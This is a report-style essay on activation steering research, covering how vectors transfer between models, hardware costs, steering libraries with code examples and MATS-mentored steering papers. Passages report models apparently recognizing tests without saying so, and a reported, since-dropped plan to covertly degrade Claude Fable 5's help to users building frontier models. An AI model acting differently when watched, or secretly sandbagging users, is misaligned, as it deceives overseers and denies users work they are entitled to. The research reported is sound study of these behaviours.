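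How much of the effect survived depended on the prompts the researchers used to fit the map. They prove that a linear map transfers directions between two models when the models correspond linearly on the data it covers, which would explain why earlier attempts failed when the subject changed. So at least some of what researchers learn from a small model applies to others. But they can't tell from the transfer of a refusal direction which steering method will work best on a new model, and the studies by Michaelov and by Feng found that the best method varies.

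Testing more models would help, but it takes time and money. Michaelov and colleagues used about 7,000 GPU-hours for eight models and twelve language pairs, which would cost about $14,000 at $2 an hour. They name limited coverage as the study's main weakness, although most earlier papers on steering a model's language tested fewer models.

### A count of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how far interpretability research lags behind the available models. They started with the 411 works cited in the 2024 primer on transformers by Ferrando and colleagues. They removed surveys, tutorials, papers without experiments on models, anything published before 2019, and papers that studied only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models. This left 184 papers. For each paper, they identified the largest model studied and looked up its MMLU score on public leaderboards. A few models,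 mostly older ones, had no score, so the researchers estimated one from models of similar size.

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. Among the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied no model that scored above 40 percent, and only a small group studied models that scored 70 percent or more. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

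Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues accept that the gap arose partly because capable open models did not exist earlier. But they point out that many researchers kept using weak models after better ones came out, and they attribute this to the hardware needed to run large models and the engineering needed to spread one model over many GPUs.

This explanation is plausible, but the count can't confirm it. The primer came out in spring 2024, so the papers since February 2023 cover little more than a year. Llama 2 appeared almost halfway through that period, and some of the later papers must have reported experiments that began before it. Researchers may also prefer a small model for reasons unrelated to engineering, such as the speed and tools that *Pando* mentions. The sample also comes from one primer's citations and covers interpretability in general, not just steering. Steering papers on Llama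 2 would mostly use models that score above the line, since even its smallest version scores about 45 percent.

Of ten later papers on steering or interpretability, dated October 2025 to November 2026, six experimented only on models with at most about 9 billion weights: *ActivationReasoning*, *Pando*, the language study, the 2026 papers by Gao and by Ye, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which ran twelve models on one 48 GB card. *Angular Steering* went up to 13 billion, Pham and colleagues to 27 billion, Feng and colleagues to 70 billion, and Armstrong and colleagues to 72 billion. These ten papers are not a random sample and can't replace the survey of 184, but they show that many teams still work with models about the size of Llama 2 7B.

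However, models of that size have become much better. Gemma 2 9B scores about 71 percent on MMLU, slightly more than the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 scored a year earlier. Most of the recent papers use models that would easily pass the 40 percent line, even though these models take up little more memory than those of 2023. Small teams got more capable models without buying more hardware because the companies learned to train better small models.

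### Models that are too large

Some open models remain out of reach because of their size. In late October 2026, The Next Web reported, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion weights. At 2 bytes each, they take up 2,000 GB. A team can cut a model's memory to a quarter by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

| Model | Memory at 16 bits | 80 GB cards | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB cards |
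|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 54 GB | 1 | 14 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 140 GB | 2 | 35 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 11 | 203 GB | 3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 500 GB | 7 |

The table counts only the weights, so a real experiment needs some extra memory. A mixture-of-experts design would not reduce the memory needed, because different tokens use different weights and all the weights have to be available.

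Servers for this work usually hold eight cards, so running Large 4 at 16 bits would take four servers. The 32 cards would cost $64 an hour at $2 each. Extracting a vector from a thousand contrast pairs, or 200,000 tokens, would take about four minutes and cost less than $5 if the model used all its weights for every token and each card sustained 50 trillion operations per second, the speed assumed for the earlier estimates. But keeping the servers running for a four-week project would cost about $43,000, compared with about $1,300 for a single card.

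Large models also require different skills. When a model is split across several graphics cards, each card may hold only some of the numbers that a hook needs to read or change. A researcher then has to make the steering code work with the code that splits the model, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out. Shared remote hosting, where many teams send their experiments to one running copy of the model, can spare researchers much of this work.

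Compression is the cheaper way around the problem. Feng and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B in 4-bit form, which let its weights fit on a single 80 GB card. Rounding the weights also changes the activations slightly, so strictly speaking the result applies to the compressed model. At 4 bits, Large 4 would fit on one eight-card server with 140 GB to spare, at $16 an hour. A funded university group could afford this, but it is far more hardware than the single card used for the early steering papers.

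It is also less clear how well steering works on very large models. In his 2024 post, Turner wrote that nobody had definitively proven that the technique would scale to models with more than 100 billion weights, though he thought it increasingly likely. He was about to test it on large internal models at Google DeepMind. Google later published a negative result on its Gemini models.

### Models that are closed

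Small teams cannot steer Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's GPT models, whatever their budget, because the developers keep the weights secret. Orgad and colleagues see a tension in this, because worries about the safety of the most powerful models motivate much interpretability research, but most of its methods work only on open-weight models.

The transfer method of Armstrong and colleagues doesn't get around this, because fitting the map requires activations from both models and adding the translated vector requires access to the second one. Outsiders would need the company's cooperation, perhaps through an interface that lets approved researchers read and change activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Bucknall and Trager called for more transparent interfaces of this kind.

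Companies have full access to their own models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system at Anthropic that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences, which is a way of reading activations rather than steering them. They used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release and found cases where the model appeared to recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic released the training code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can repeat the method, though not on Opus 4.6, because they don't have its activations.

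Anthropic also intervened on the activations of a later model, Claude Mythos. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looked in the activations for signs that the model had recognized a test without saying so, then studied what happened when researchers suppressed those representations. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed a test may behave worse in ordinary use, and suppressing the recognition is a way to find out. Outside teams can run the same experiment on an open model, but the results may not apply to Mythos.

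Anthropic also planned to steer a model that customers were using. Its official *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated June 9, 2026, and the programmer and technology blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the relevant passage the next day. According to the passage, when users asked for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective without telling them, through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". It is unclear from the passage how often the company used steering vectors, or whether it had used them at all by then.

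The plan drew heavy criticism and Anthropic dropped it within 48 hours, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 now visibly hands such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a June 11 changelog entry in the system card, Anthropic acknowledges that a previous version described the initial safeguards. Customers could not have checked for steering themselves, because they saw only the text of the replies.

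## What did the software libraries add?

A steering hook takes five lines of ordinary code in PyTorch, the free library in which most open language models run. Specialized libraries cut this to about three, but they were more useful for finding where to attach the hook in an unfamiliar model, and later for running models too large or too slow for a small team's own setup.

### One intervention, written three ways

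Suppose a team already has a steering vector v for GPT-2-XL and a coefficient c. It wants to add c·v to the residual stream just before layer 6, at every token position, while the model processes "I love dogs". With a plain PyTorch hook, the code is:

```python
def add_vector(module, args):
    return (args[0] + c * v,) + args[1:]
handle = model.transformer.h[6].register_forward_pre_hook(add_vector)
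out = model(**inputs)
handle.remove()
```

The first two lines define a function that receives a layer's inputs, the first of which, `args[0]`, is the residual stream. The function adds c·v to the residual stream and passes on the other inputs unchanged. The third line attaches the function to layer 6, which GPT-2's code stores as `transformer.h[6]`, counting from zero. The fourth line runs the model on the tokenized prompt, and the last detaches the function. If the researcher forgets the last line, the function keeps changing every later run without any error message.

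NNsight, the library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, needs three lines:

```python
with model.trace("I love dogs"):
    model.transformer.h[6].input[:] += c * v
    out = model.output.save()
```

The first line starts a forward pass. The second changes the input to layer 6 during that pass. The third saves the model's output, because NNsight discards unsaved values. The researcher doesn't have to write a function or detach a hook, but still has to know that GPT-2's layers are in `transformer.h`.

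TransformerLens removes that last requirement:

```python
def add_vector(stream, hook):
    return stream + c * v
out = model.run_with_hooks("I love dogs", fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_in", add_vector)])
```

The function receives the residual stream as its own argument, along with information about the access point that it can ignore. `run_with_hooks` attaches the function, runs the model and then detaches the function. The name `blocks.6.hook_in` works for both GPT-2 and Llama, although Llama's underlying code keeps its layers in `model.layers`.

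Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues make a similar comparison with a different intervention. They set three of the numbers inside layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, which can reverse the meaning of the model's answer, changing "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes six lines of code with PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight.

The prompts in the three snippets above also differ in length. The third runs on four tokens and the other two on three, because TransformerLens puts a start-of-text marker in front of the prompt by default and GPT-2's usual tokenizer does not. This difference is easy to miss, and a researcher who moves an experiment from one library to another can get different results without changing the vector, layer or coefficient.

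A researcher can even steer without a hook. *Implementing activation steering*, a forum tutorial, lists five approaches, one of which is to edit a bias. A bias is a fixed list of numbers that a layer adds to its output. The feedforward part of layer 5 in GPT-2-XL ends with a bias, and its output goes straight into the stream before layer 6, so this line has the same effect as the hook:

```python
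model.transformer.h[5].mlp.c_proj.bias.data += c * v
```

Steering added to a model's bias stays until the researcher subtracts the same numbers, and saving the model also saves the steering. Llama's feedforward layers have no bias, so a researcher would have to add one to use this method.

### TransformerLens and Anthropic's internal tool

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. In its documentation, Nanda recalls being extremely frustrated with the free tools then available, because plenty of good software existed for using and training models but very little for studying their internals. Nanda wanted people outside AI companies to be able to enter the field with a small model and a Colab notebook, which runs code on Google's computers through a browser.

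At Anthropic, Nanda had worked with a tool called Garcon. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the company built it because ordinary hooks in a notebook stop working once a model no longer fits on one machine. A researcher started a server that held the model and connected to it from a notebook. The researcher could then send a function to any named "probe point", such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`, and the server ran it during the forward pass. The function could save, change or summarize the activations.

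Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, built on Anthropic's existing systems. The interpretability team came to use it for nearly all its work, even on models small enough to run in a notebook. Garcon kept a model loaded on a server, so researchers didn't have to wait for it to load at the start of each experiment.

Anthropic published a description of Garcon but not the code, which depended on the company's own infrastructure. According to the TransformerLens documentation, Garcon's interface heavily inspired the open library's core features. TransformerLens gave outsiders the named access points, but it ran on the user's own machine and had no equivalent of Garcon's server.

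By January 2023 TransformerLens had a tutorial meant to get a reader doing practical interpretability research in a weekend, with no hardware beyond a free Colab account. The tutorial's author, who posts as StefanHex, loads GPT-2 and saves nearly all its internal activations in a dictionary, under names such as `blocks.1.hook_resid_pre` for the residual stream before layer 1. He then overwrites the stream at one position with values from another prompt, which changes the model's predicted surname from Hart to Carroll. The tutorial is about reverse engineering, but a reader can adapt this code for steering just by adding a vector instead of overwriting one.

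#### The cost of a uniform interface

For several years, TransformerLens got its uniform names by rewriting models. Contributors had to fit every new architecture into Nanda's single transformer implementation. An analysis written for one model could then run on all the others, but each new architecture took a lot of work, and any difference from the official version could introduce a bug. Larson (2026) calls this the biggest pain point of the earlier versions in *TransformerLens 3.0*. Support for new models lagged behind the field, and requests for missing ones accumulated.

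Version 3.0, released on April 17, 2026, keeps the official implementation from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models and publishes the standard software for running them. For each architecture, a contributor writes an adapter that identifies the attention, feedforward and other parts of the official code. The library then puts its usual access points on those parts. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families. Version 3.0 started with 48 architectures, which included 9,000 models because one adapter covers all the sizes and fine-tuned versions that share an architecture.

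Not all of these models have been fully checked. A test suite compares each adapter's output with the official model's, and a public table shows which models have passed, but the suite doesn't yet cover Mamba models, which aren't transformers. The first 3.0 release also dropped the option to spread a model over several GPUs, and the replacement is still being worked out, according to TransformerLens's migration guide. So the new version gives small teams a much wider choice of models, but mostly ones that fit on a single GPU.

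Existing code usually needs little more than a new loading command. The old name `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` still works alongside the new `blocks.0.hook_in`. The biggest change in behavior comes from the weights, which earlier versions simplified on loading. This left the predictions the same but altered some activations. In GPT-2's residual stream, the difference is one number subtracted from every entry at a given position. The next normalization step removes any such offset, so it should hardly affect a steering vector, but it can confuse anyone comparing raw activations from the two versions.

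The library also depends on very few people. Bryce Meyer, who maintained it after Nanda and designed the new version, had to step back before the release. Jonah Larson, a software engineer who began contributing in the fall of 2025, took over as the main maintainer in February 2026. *TransformerLens bridge funding*, a request on Manifund, a website for small charitable grants, asked for $10,000 for Meyer's work on the redesign. The computing for a single study by Michaelov and colleagues cost more than that.

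### How NNsight lets many users share one model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NNsight so that a researcher can write an experiment on a laptop and run it on a large model hosted elsewhere. Garcon also supported remote experiments, but TransformerLens left that feature out.

In the version the NNsight paper describes, NNsight records the operations in the three-line snippet as an "intervention graph" before applying them to the model. For the steering example, the graph has steps to read the stream before layer 6, multiply v by c, add the product to the stream and write the result back. NNsight can store this graph as text and send it to a remote server, which inserts the steps into the model's forward pass.

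The graph cannot contain a loop. A researcher can use a value from layer 5 to change layer 10, but not the reverse in the same pass, because the model computes layer 5 first.

Recording the operations before running them makes errors harder to trace, because the values don't exist yet when the researcher writes the code. *vLLM-Lens*, which presents a newer tool for fast inference servers, describes this approach as difficult to debug.

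#### What happens on the server

The server belongs to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded service that a team at Northeastern University in Boston runs on computers at the University of Illinois. To use it, the researcher adds `remote=True` to the `trace` command. NNsight sends the experiment to NDIF, which passes it to the computers that already hold the requested model. If the model is split over many GPUs, each receives the whole graph but handles only its own part of the weights. The server collects and returns the values the researcher asked to save.

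A server can run many researchers' experiments on one loaded copy of the model because steering doesn't change the weights. One user might add a steering vector for weddings before layer 6 while another reads activations at layer 20. The server applies each user's changes only to that user's request. Users who want to work with the weights receive a copy, so they can't damage the original.

Sharing a hosted copy saves the most hardware with the largest models. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B needs eleven 80 GB cards, so ten teams that each hosted their own would need 110, and most of the cards would be idle while the teams wrote code or read results. If the teams shared one copy, eleven cards could be enough, though the teams might sometimes have to wait for one another.

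Garcon's users sent arbitrary Python code to the server, which is reasonable among colleagues but dangerous with strangers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that each user therefore needed a separate copy of the model. According to Anthropic's description, however, several users could share a server, since it kept their saved results apart. Both accounts could be right if sharing was possible but safe only among people who trusted each other. A public service such as NDIF needs stricter separation, which the intervention graph was meant to provide.

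Petals, an older public service, avoided the problem by keeping each researcher's code on the researcher's own machine, so it had to send activations to that machine and back for every intervention. NDIF does the calculation where the model runs and returns only the requested results, which made it much faster than Petals in the team's tests of interventions.

#### Which models NDIF offers

NDIF opened Llama 3.1 405B to selected researchers through a pilot program that took applications until the end of 2024. In 2026, NDIF's *Get Started* page lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, all free. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, and NDIF offers to load other models on request. People who don't program can run experiments in a browser with Workbench.

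The service is free, but users of its publicly funded computers need an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. A student in Hanoi can install NNsight and run it locally, but would need an American collaborator to steer the 405-billion-weight model through the service. Some models also require permission from the company that made them. NDIF enforces this through Hugging Face, because NNsight has to download a description of the model from there before it can send a request.

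### repeng and home computers

Theia Vogel wrote repeng, the library behind the honesty vector on vgel.me, for people who want to make a vector without learning about hooks at all. The user provides contrast pairs and calls two functions:

```python
vector = ControlVector.train(model, tokenizer, dataset)
model.set_control(vector, 2)
```

The first line runs all the prompts and finds one direction per layer. The second sets the vector and its coefficient, which steer any text the model generates afterward. Vogel's example applies the vector at 13 of Mistral-7B's 32 layers instead of just one.

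repeng finds the directions by principal component analysis. Let d_{l,i} be the difference between the activations of the two prompts in pair i at layer l. The method looks for the vector of length 1 along which these differences vary most:

$$u_l = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\ \operatorname{Var}_i\left(u \cdot d_{l,i}\right)$$

The mean-difference formula gives a vector whose length reflects how far apart the two sets of activations are, but u_l always has length 1, so the coefficient alone determines the strength. A coefficient of 2 in repeng is therefore not directly comparable to a coefficient of 2 in the work of Panickssery and colleagues. The variance is the same for u_l and −u_l, so a program has to check which one points toward honesty.

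Once the vector exists, a user can adjust its strength by changing a single number. Vogel asked Mistral-7B what it would tell its boss if it were late for work after a party. With the honesty vector at −2, the model's answer was to claim that the sky was green and that it hadn't gone out the day before. At −1.5, the answer was a more believable lie, that the party had been a work event. At +3, the output became repetitive text about a global pandemic.

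Vogel took some of the code from a program by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and other institutions. They had released it with their October 2023 paper on representation engineering, their name for reading and steering activations. Vogel also took their list of about 300 facts and based most of the prompts on theirs. The MIT license on their code allowed this as long as the copyright notice stayed in place. The package for version 0.3.0 of repeng is 11.6 kilobytes, not much larger than a single steering vector for Llama 2 7B.

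repeng can also save a vector in the format used by llama.cpp, a free program that runs compressed models on ordinary computers. A user can make the vector once on a rented GPU and then apply it at home, whatever compression the home copy of the model uses. Because compression alters the activations, the best coefficient may change too. When Vogel released this version, repeng could not make vectors for mixture-of-experts models, though Vogel thought this was fixable.

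This brought steering to people who had no plans to write a paper. In *Representation Engineering*, Willison (2024) recommended Vogel's post to a large audience of programmers and called the vectors "surprisingly easy to both create and apply". Vogel's examples included a lazy coding assistant, a model that wrote as if high on psychedelic drugs, and a car dealership's chatbot that stayed on the subject of cars when users tried to change it.

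### Other libraries and the move to fast servers

Several other libraries serve much the same purpose as TransformerLens or NNsight. David Bau, who now directs NDIF, released baukit in 2022 as short tools for reading and editing activations. Pyvene, published in 2024, lets users define an intervention through a configuration instead of writing a hook. Zhengxuan Wu, who led that project, has also made it run on top of NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared these libraries on a single machine and found that patching took about the same time in most tests. They advise researchers to choose by features and convenience.

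IBM published a steering library alongside *Programming refusal with conditional activation steering*, a 2025 conference paper. Unlike the usual method, the library steers a model only when its activations match a second vector that represents a type of request, such as a request for medical advice. The model can then refuse one kind of question and answer the rest normally. IBM's newer toolkit, *AI Steerability 360* (2026), collects methods from many groups. IBM's *Activation Addition (ActAdd)* shows the 2023 method of Turner and colleagues as a ready-made component running on GPT-2-XL.

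All these tools originally relied on Hugging Face's standard software, which is easy to modify but slow at generating text. Companies that serve many users run faster programs such as vLLM, which combines tokens from different requests in one forward pass. Until recently, researchers who wanted both speed and access to activations often generated text with vLLM and then ran that text through Hugging Face's software.

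A program that steers inside vLLM has to track which tokens belong to which user, because one forward pass can contain tokens from several requests. Suppose a pass contains five tokens from the first user's request and one each from the second and third users' requests. If only the second user wants steering, the program has to add the vector to the sixth token and leave the other six alone. The mix changes from pass to pass as requests arrive and finish, so the program must check it each time.

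Several teams have solved this since 2025. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) report that *EasySteer*, their project at Zhejiang University in China, is 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as earlier steering frameworks. It comes with precomputed vectors for eight areas of use. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) lets a user set the vector, layers and coefficient separately for each request. *OrigaMI* (2026) is a complete serving system with built-in interpretability applications.

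The UK government's AI Security Institute published *vLLM-Lens* in 2026 for models that other tools could not handle. In one test, vLLM-Lens generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-weight model while saving activations from one layer. It was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard software and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The institute ran the test on the same computers it had used to tune vLLM-Lens, which may have favored it. It expected an upcoming version of NNsight to close most of the gap. The institute also ran lie-detection tests on Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, in under five minutes on 16 H100 cards. At $2 an hour per card, that would cost less than $3, not counting the time to load the model.

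Generating answers uses most of the computing in a steering project, so a tool that generates text ten times as fast lets a team test up to ten times as many settings for the same money.

### Which libraries did the main steering papers use?

If specialized libraries had made the early work possible, the early papers should have used them. About half did.

| Work | How the code changes activations |
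|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, GPT-2-XL (2023) | Very probably TransformerLens |
| Li and colleagues, truth vector (2023) | baukit |
| Center for AI Safety and others (2023) | Their own wrappers |
| Panickssery and colleagues (2023) | Their own wrappers |

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the team used TransformerLens for the GPT-2-XL work. In a forum comment, co-author Ulisse Mini was impressed that a reader had got TransformerLens running on Colab, and Mini mentioned having a notebook too. The wedding example also includes a start marker, which TransformerLens adds by default. But the team also published a notebook that builds the method from scratch, so readers could repeat it without the library.

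The documentation of steering_vectors, another small library, describes the wrappers in the last two projects. A wrapper is a new layer that contains the original layer, calls it with the same inputs, then saves or changes the result. But a team needs a new wrapper for every type of model and layer, and the altered structure can surprise later users of the code. Neither problem was serious for Panickssery and colleagues, who worked only with Llama 2.

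Other people then copied the wrappers. *Implementing activation steering* credits "Nina" (Panickssery) as the source from which its author first learned of the approach and how to steer. repeng is derived from the other set of wrappers. For newcomers, the code released with a paper could serve the same purpose as a library.

Writing this code by hand caused mistakes. One reader who tried to reproduce Panickssery's numbers for Llama 2 had left out a normalization step, and got matching results only after Panickssery pointed to the official code for the forward pass. TransformerLens users were less likely to make that mistake, but the library's rewritten models could differ from the official ones.

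The dates also limit how much the libraries can explain. TransformerLens and baukit existed before the 2023 papers, but repeng and pyvene came afterward, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published their paper on NNsight in 2024. These later tools may have helped steering spread, though nobody seems to have counted how many steering papers use each one. NDIF claims on its website more than 1,000 research citations and users at more than 100 universities and laboratories, but it doesn't separate steering from other work. The TransformerLens documentation lists eight research projects that used the library, and none is mainly about steering a language model, but the list is weak evidence because it has hardly changed since 2023.

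A rough estimate of the time saved supports the same conclusion. If a competent programmer needs two working days, or 16 hours, to write and debug a wrapper, that is about 8 percent of the 190 hours Gavin Leech logged on the GPT-2-XL paper. A library that saved all 16 hours would be welcome, but its absence would rarely have stopped a project. Teams would have found it much harder to do without PyTorch and Hugging Face's software, which were not made for steering but gave every team a working implementation of the model to put a hook in.

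The libraries add more for very large models. Writing a wrapper for Llama 2 7B takes little time, but hosting a 405-billion-weight model takes hardware and engineering that most small teams lack. NDIF provides both, and the vLLM tools reduce the engineering for teams that can rent the hardware.

AI systems now do some of the programming too. The UK institute found that coding agents could add new hooks to *vLLM-Lens* fairly easily, although they struggled to understand vLLM itself. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft TransformerLens adapters for new architectures, and hopes to eventually automate the whole job.

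## How did mentorship programs produce steering papers?

Several people who wrote early steering code were new to AI safety research and had joined MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The program pairs newcomers with experienced researchers and covers their costs for two or three months of research, mostly in Berkeley, California, or in London. Its participants helped steer a maze-solving network in early 2023 and steered Llama 2 that summer. Most of the maze team also worked on the GPT-2-XL post, which came out between those two projects, but its credits list a grant, not MATS.

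### How MATS works

Each mentor or small group of mentors leads a "stream" with its own research agenda, and fellows apply to the streams they want to join. In 2023 the mentors did most of the selection, usually with their own questions and tasks. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports 461 applicants for that summer. Of these, 69 got into a month of remote training, and 60 went on to eight weeks of research under 15 mentors. One mentor accepted nobody, while the least selective accepted 31 percent of their applicants.

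Fellows got housing, an office, seminars and coaching, but often only an hour or two a week of their mentor's time. About a quarter had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter picked a project from a list or had one assigned. The rest were somewhere in between.

A separate nonprofit, AI Safety Support, paid that summer's fellows $40 an hour. The rate fell to $30 the next winter, after former fellows said in a survey that they would have come for $13.50 on average. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that the lower rate made room for about 18 more people. MATS also reimbursed computing costs.

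By 2026, fellows had their own computing budgets. That autumn, MATS offered them $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The computing budget had been smaller in the summer, and for January 2027 MATS has doubled the autumn amount for technical projects.

| Cohort | Research phase | Stipend | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 8 weeks | $40 an hour | Costs reimbursed |
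| Winter 2023–24 | 10 weeks | $30 an hour | Costs reimbursed |
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month |

At 40 hours a week, $40 an hour is about $6,400 a month, so stipends have only returned to their 2023 level. The computing budget is large for steering. At $2 per GPU-hour, $8,000 a month keeps five or six graphics cards running day and night, or pays for 48,000 Llama 2 vectors at 17 cents each. A fellow could still use it up on a large comparison of methods. The language study by Michaelov and colleagues, at about $14,000, would take three quarters of a ten-week budget.

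Selection has also become more uniform. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS gave all applicants a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who wanted to do experimental work also took standard assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors reviewed and ranked the applicants to their streams only after these tests. The final match also uses the applicants' rankings.

Fellows can apply for an extension after the main program, and most turn their results into a paper, often their first, during this time. In 2023, 25 of the 33 applicants got an extension, which ran from mid-September to January 1. Extensions now last 6 to 12 months and pay $7,680 a month, and more than 80 percent of applicants get one.

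### The cheese vector

Alex Turner mentored Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer in MATS 3.0, the program's third round, in the winter of 2022–23. They studied a small network of 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the top right instead. The team wanted to know what goals the network had learned.

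Turner suggested running the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first. This gave a "cheese vector" of 32,768 numbers at a point about halfway through the network. The first edit the team tried was subtracting this vector on every forward pass, and it made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time.

The team computed the difference that the cheese makes to the activations only once per maze, with the mouse on its starting square, and subtracted this vector wherever the mouse went. On the starting square, the subtraction gives the activations for the same maze without cheese. On other squares the terms no longer cancel exactly, so exact cancellation can't explain the effect there. The vector from one maze also worked in other mazes that had cheese in the same place.

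The two fellows did much of the work that turned this into a research project. Mini mapped which way the mouse tends to go from every square and wrote much of the supporting code. Grietzer ran the statistics, fitting a model to 8,000 mazes. It correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 83.3 percent of 2,000 new mazes, while always guessing "yes" would have been right in 69.1 percent. He also found a group of activations that track the location of the cheese. By raising one of them, the team could often draw the mouse to a chosen spot, though less reliably when the spot was far from the upper right of the maze.

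Two independent researchers also contributed. Monte MacDiarmid wrote code for hooks, and David Udell helped with the writing. The work appeared in October 2023 as a formal paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), with two more co-authors and funding from outside grants.

### The same team moves to GPT-2-XL

Lisa Thiergart then joined Turner, MacDiarmid, Udell and Mini to try the idea on a language model. Turner had the original idea, led the team, found many of the vectors and wrote much of the post. MacDiarmid wrote code and ran the quantitative tests. Udell produced the sample texts and wrote and edited much of the rest of the post. Thiergart tested the effect of adding the vector at different token positions, and Mini set up the rented computers.

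Grietzer wasn't on this team, but he checked its text-generation settings as an outside researcher. He was a sensible choice because he knew the group's methods, though he was less independent of the project than a stranger would have been.

MATS helped form the group by bringing Mini and Grietzer to Turner. But a grant funded the work, and nothing in the project's credits suggests that MATS paid for it.

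### Llama 2 in the summer of 2023

Turner and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, returned as mentors for MATS 4.0 that summer. One of Hubinger's fellows was Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky. The research phase began on July 10, and Meta released Llama 2 on July 18. Panickssery published her first results on Llama 2 on July 28, in *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (2023).

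She took 5,000 pairs of answers from a sycophancy dataset that Anthropic had published, and averaged the differences in activations at a late layer of the 7-billion-weight model. Making the vector took about half an hour on one A100 card, or about $1 at $2 an hour. She tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Subtracting the vector made the model more truthful, and adding it made the model less truthful. One question in the post asks what would happen if a penny dropped from the top of the Empire State Building hit you. With the vector added, the model answered that you would be killed, and with it subtracted, that you would be fine.

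The first next step listed at the end of the post was to try a chat model. Panickssery did so within two weeks, in *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, and thanked Turner for feedback and ideas. Steering at one layer got the model to call 2 + 2 = 5 "an absolute truth". Steering against sycophancy sometimes made the model so disagreeable that it got facts wrong, and strong steering at some layers produced bad grammar and repeated words.

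In the comments, one reader asked for scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to check that steering hadn't damaged the model. Another doubted that steering did anything fine-tuning couldn't. The later paper by Panickssery and colleagues includes both MMLU scores and a comparison with fine-tuning. Alex Turner writes that the team ran the fine-tuning experiment to settle the disagreement over whether steering added anything.

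For that experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a single layer of the 7-billion-weight chat model on the same data they had used for the vector. Fine-tuning raised the share of sycophantic replies by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 14 for the vector. The two together raised it by 24.5 points, more than the sum of their separate effects, so they seem to change the model in different ways. But the researchers acknowledge that they didn't search for the best fine-tuning settings, so fine-tuning may be able to raise the share by more than it did here.

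The paper combined the work of fellows from two streams:

| Person | Role in MATS 4.0 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nina Panickssery | Fellow under Hubinger | Idea of using a dataset of contrast pairs, original code, most experiments |
| Nick Gabrieli | Fellow under Turner | Experiments on behaviors other than sycophancy and hallucination |
| Julian Schulz | Fellow under Turner | Hallucination dataset and experiments, code for scoring replies |
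| Meg Tong | Not stated | Experiments that influenced the paper, feedback |
| Evan Hubinger | Mentor | Direction and ideas for the first experiments |
| Alex Turner | Mentor | Original idea of adding activations, feedback on experiments, organizing the writing |

Panickssery labeled both of her early posts as products of MATS, and MATS's page for the paper also lists Tong as a fellow, without giving dates. The paper itself mentions MATS only in the acknowledgments. Its title page lists Panickssery, Tong and Hubinger at Anthropic, Gabrieli at Harvard, Schulz at Göttingen and Turner at a research center in Berkeley, so a reader could easily take it for an Anthropic project with some university partners.

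The main program ended on September 1, and the paper came out in December, during the extension. The credits don't show which fellows had a place in the extension.

### Why steering fits into ten weeks

MATS fellows have little time to get started. In 2023, they had to submit a research plan halfway through the eight weeks and give a ten-minute talk at the end. Panickssery got her first result on day 18 and had published four posts on steering by August 26, before the program ended.

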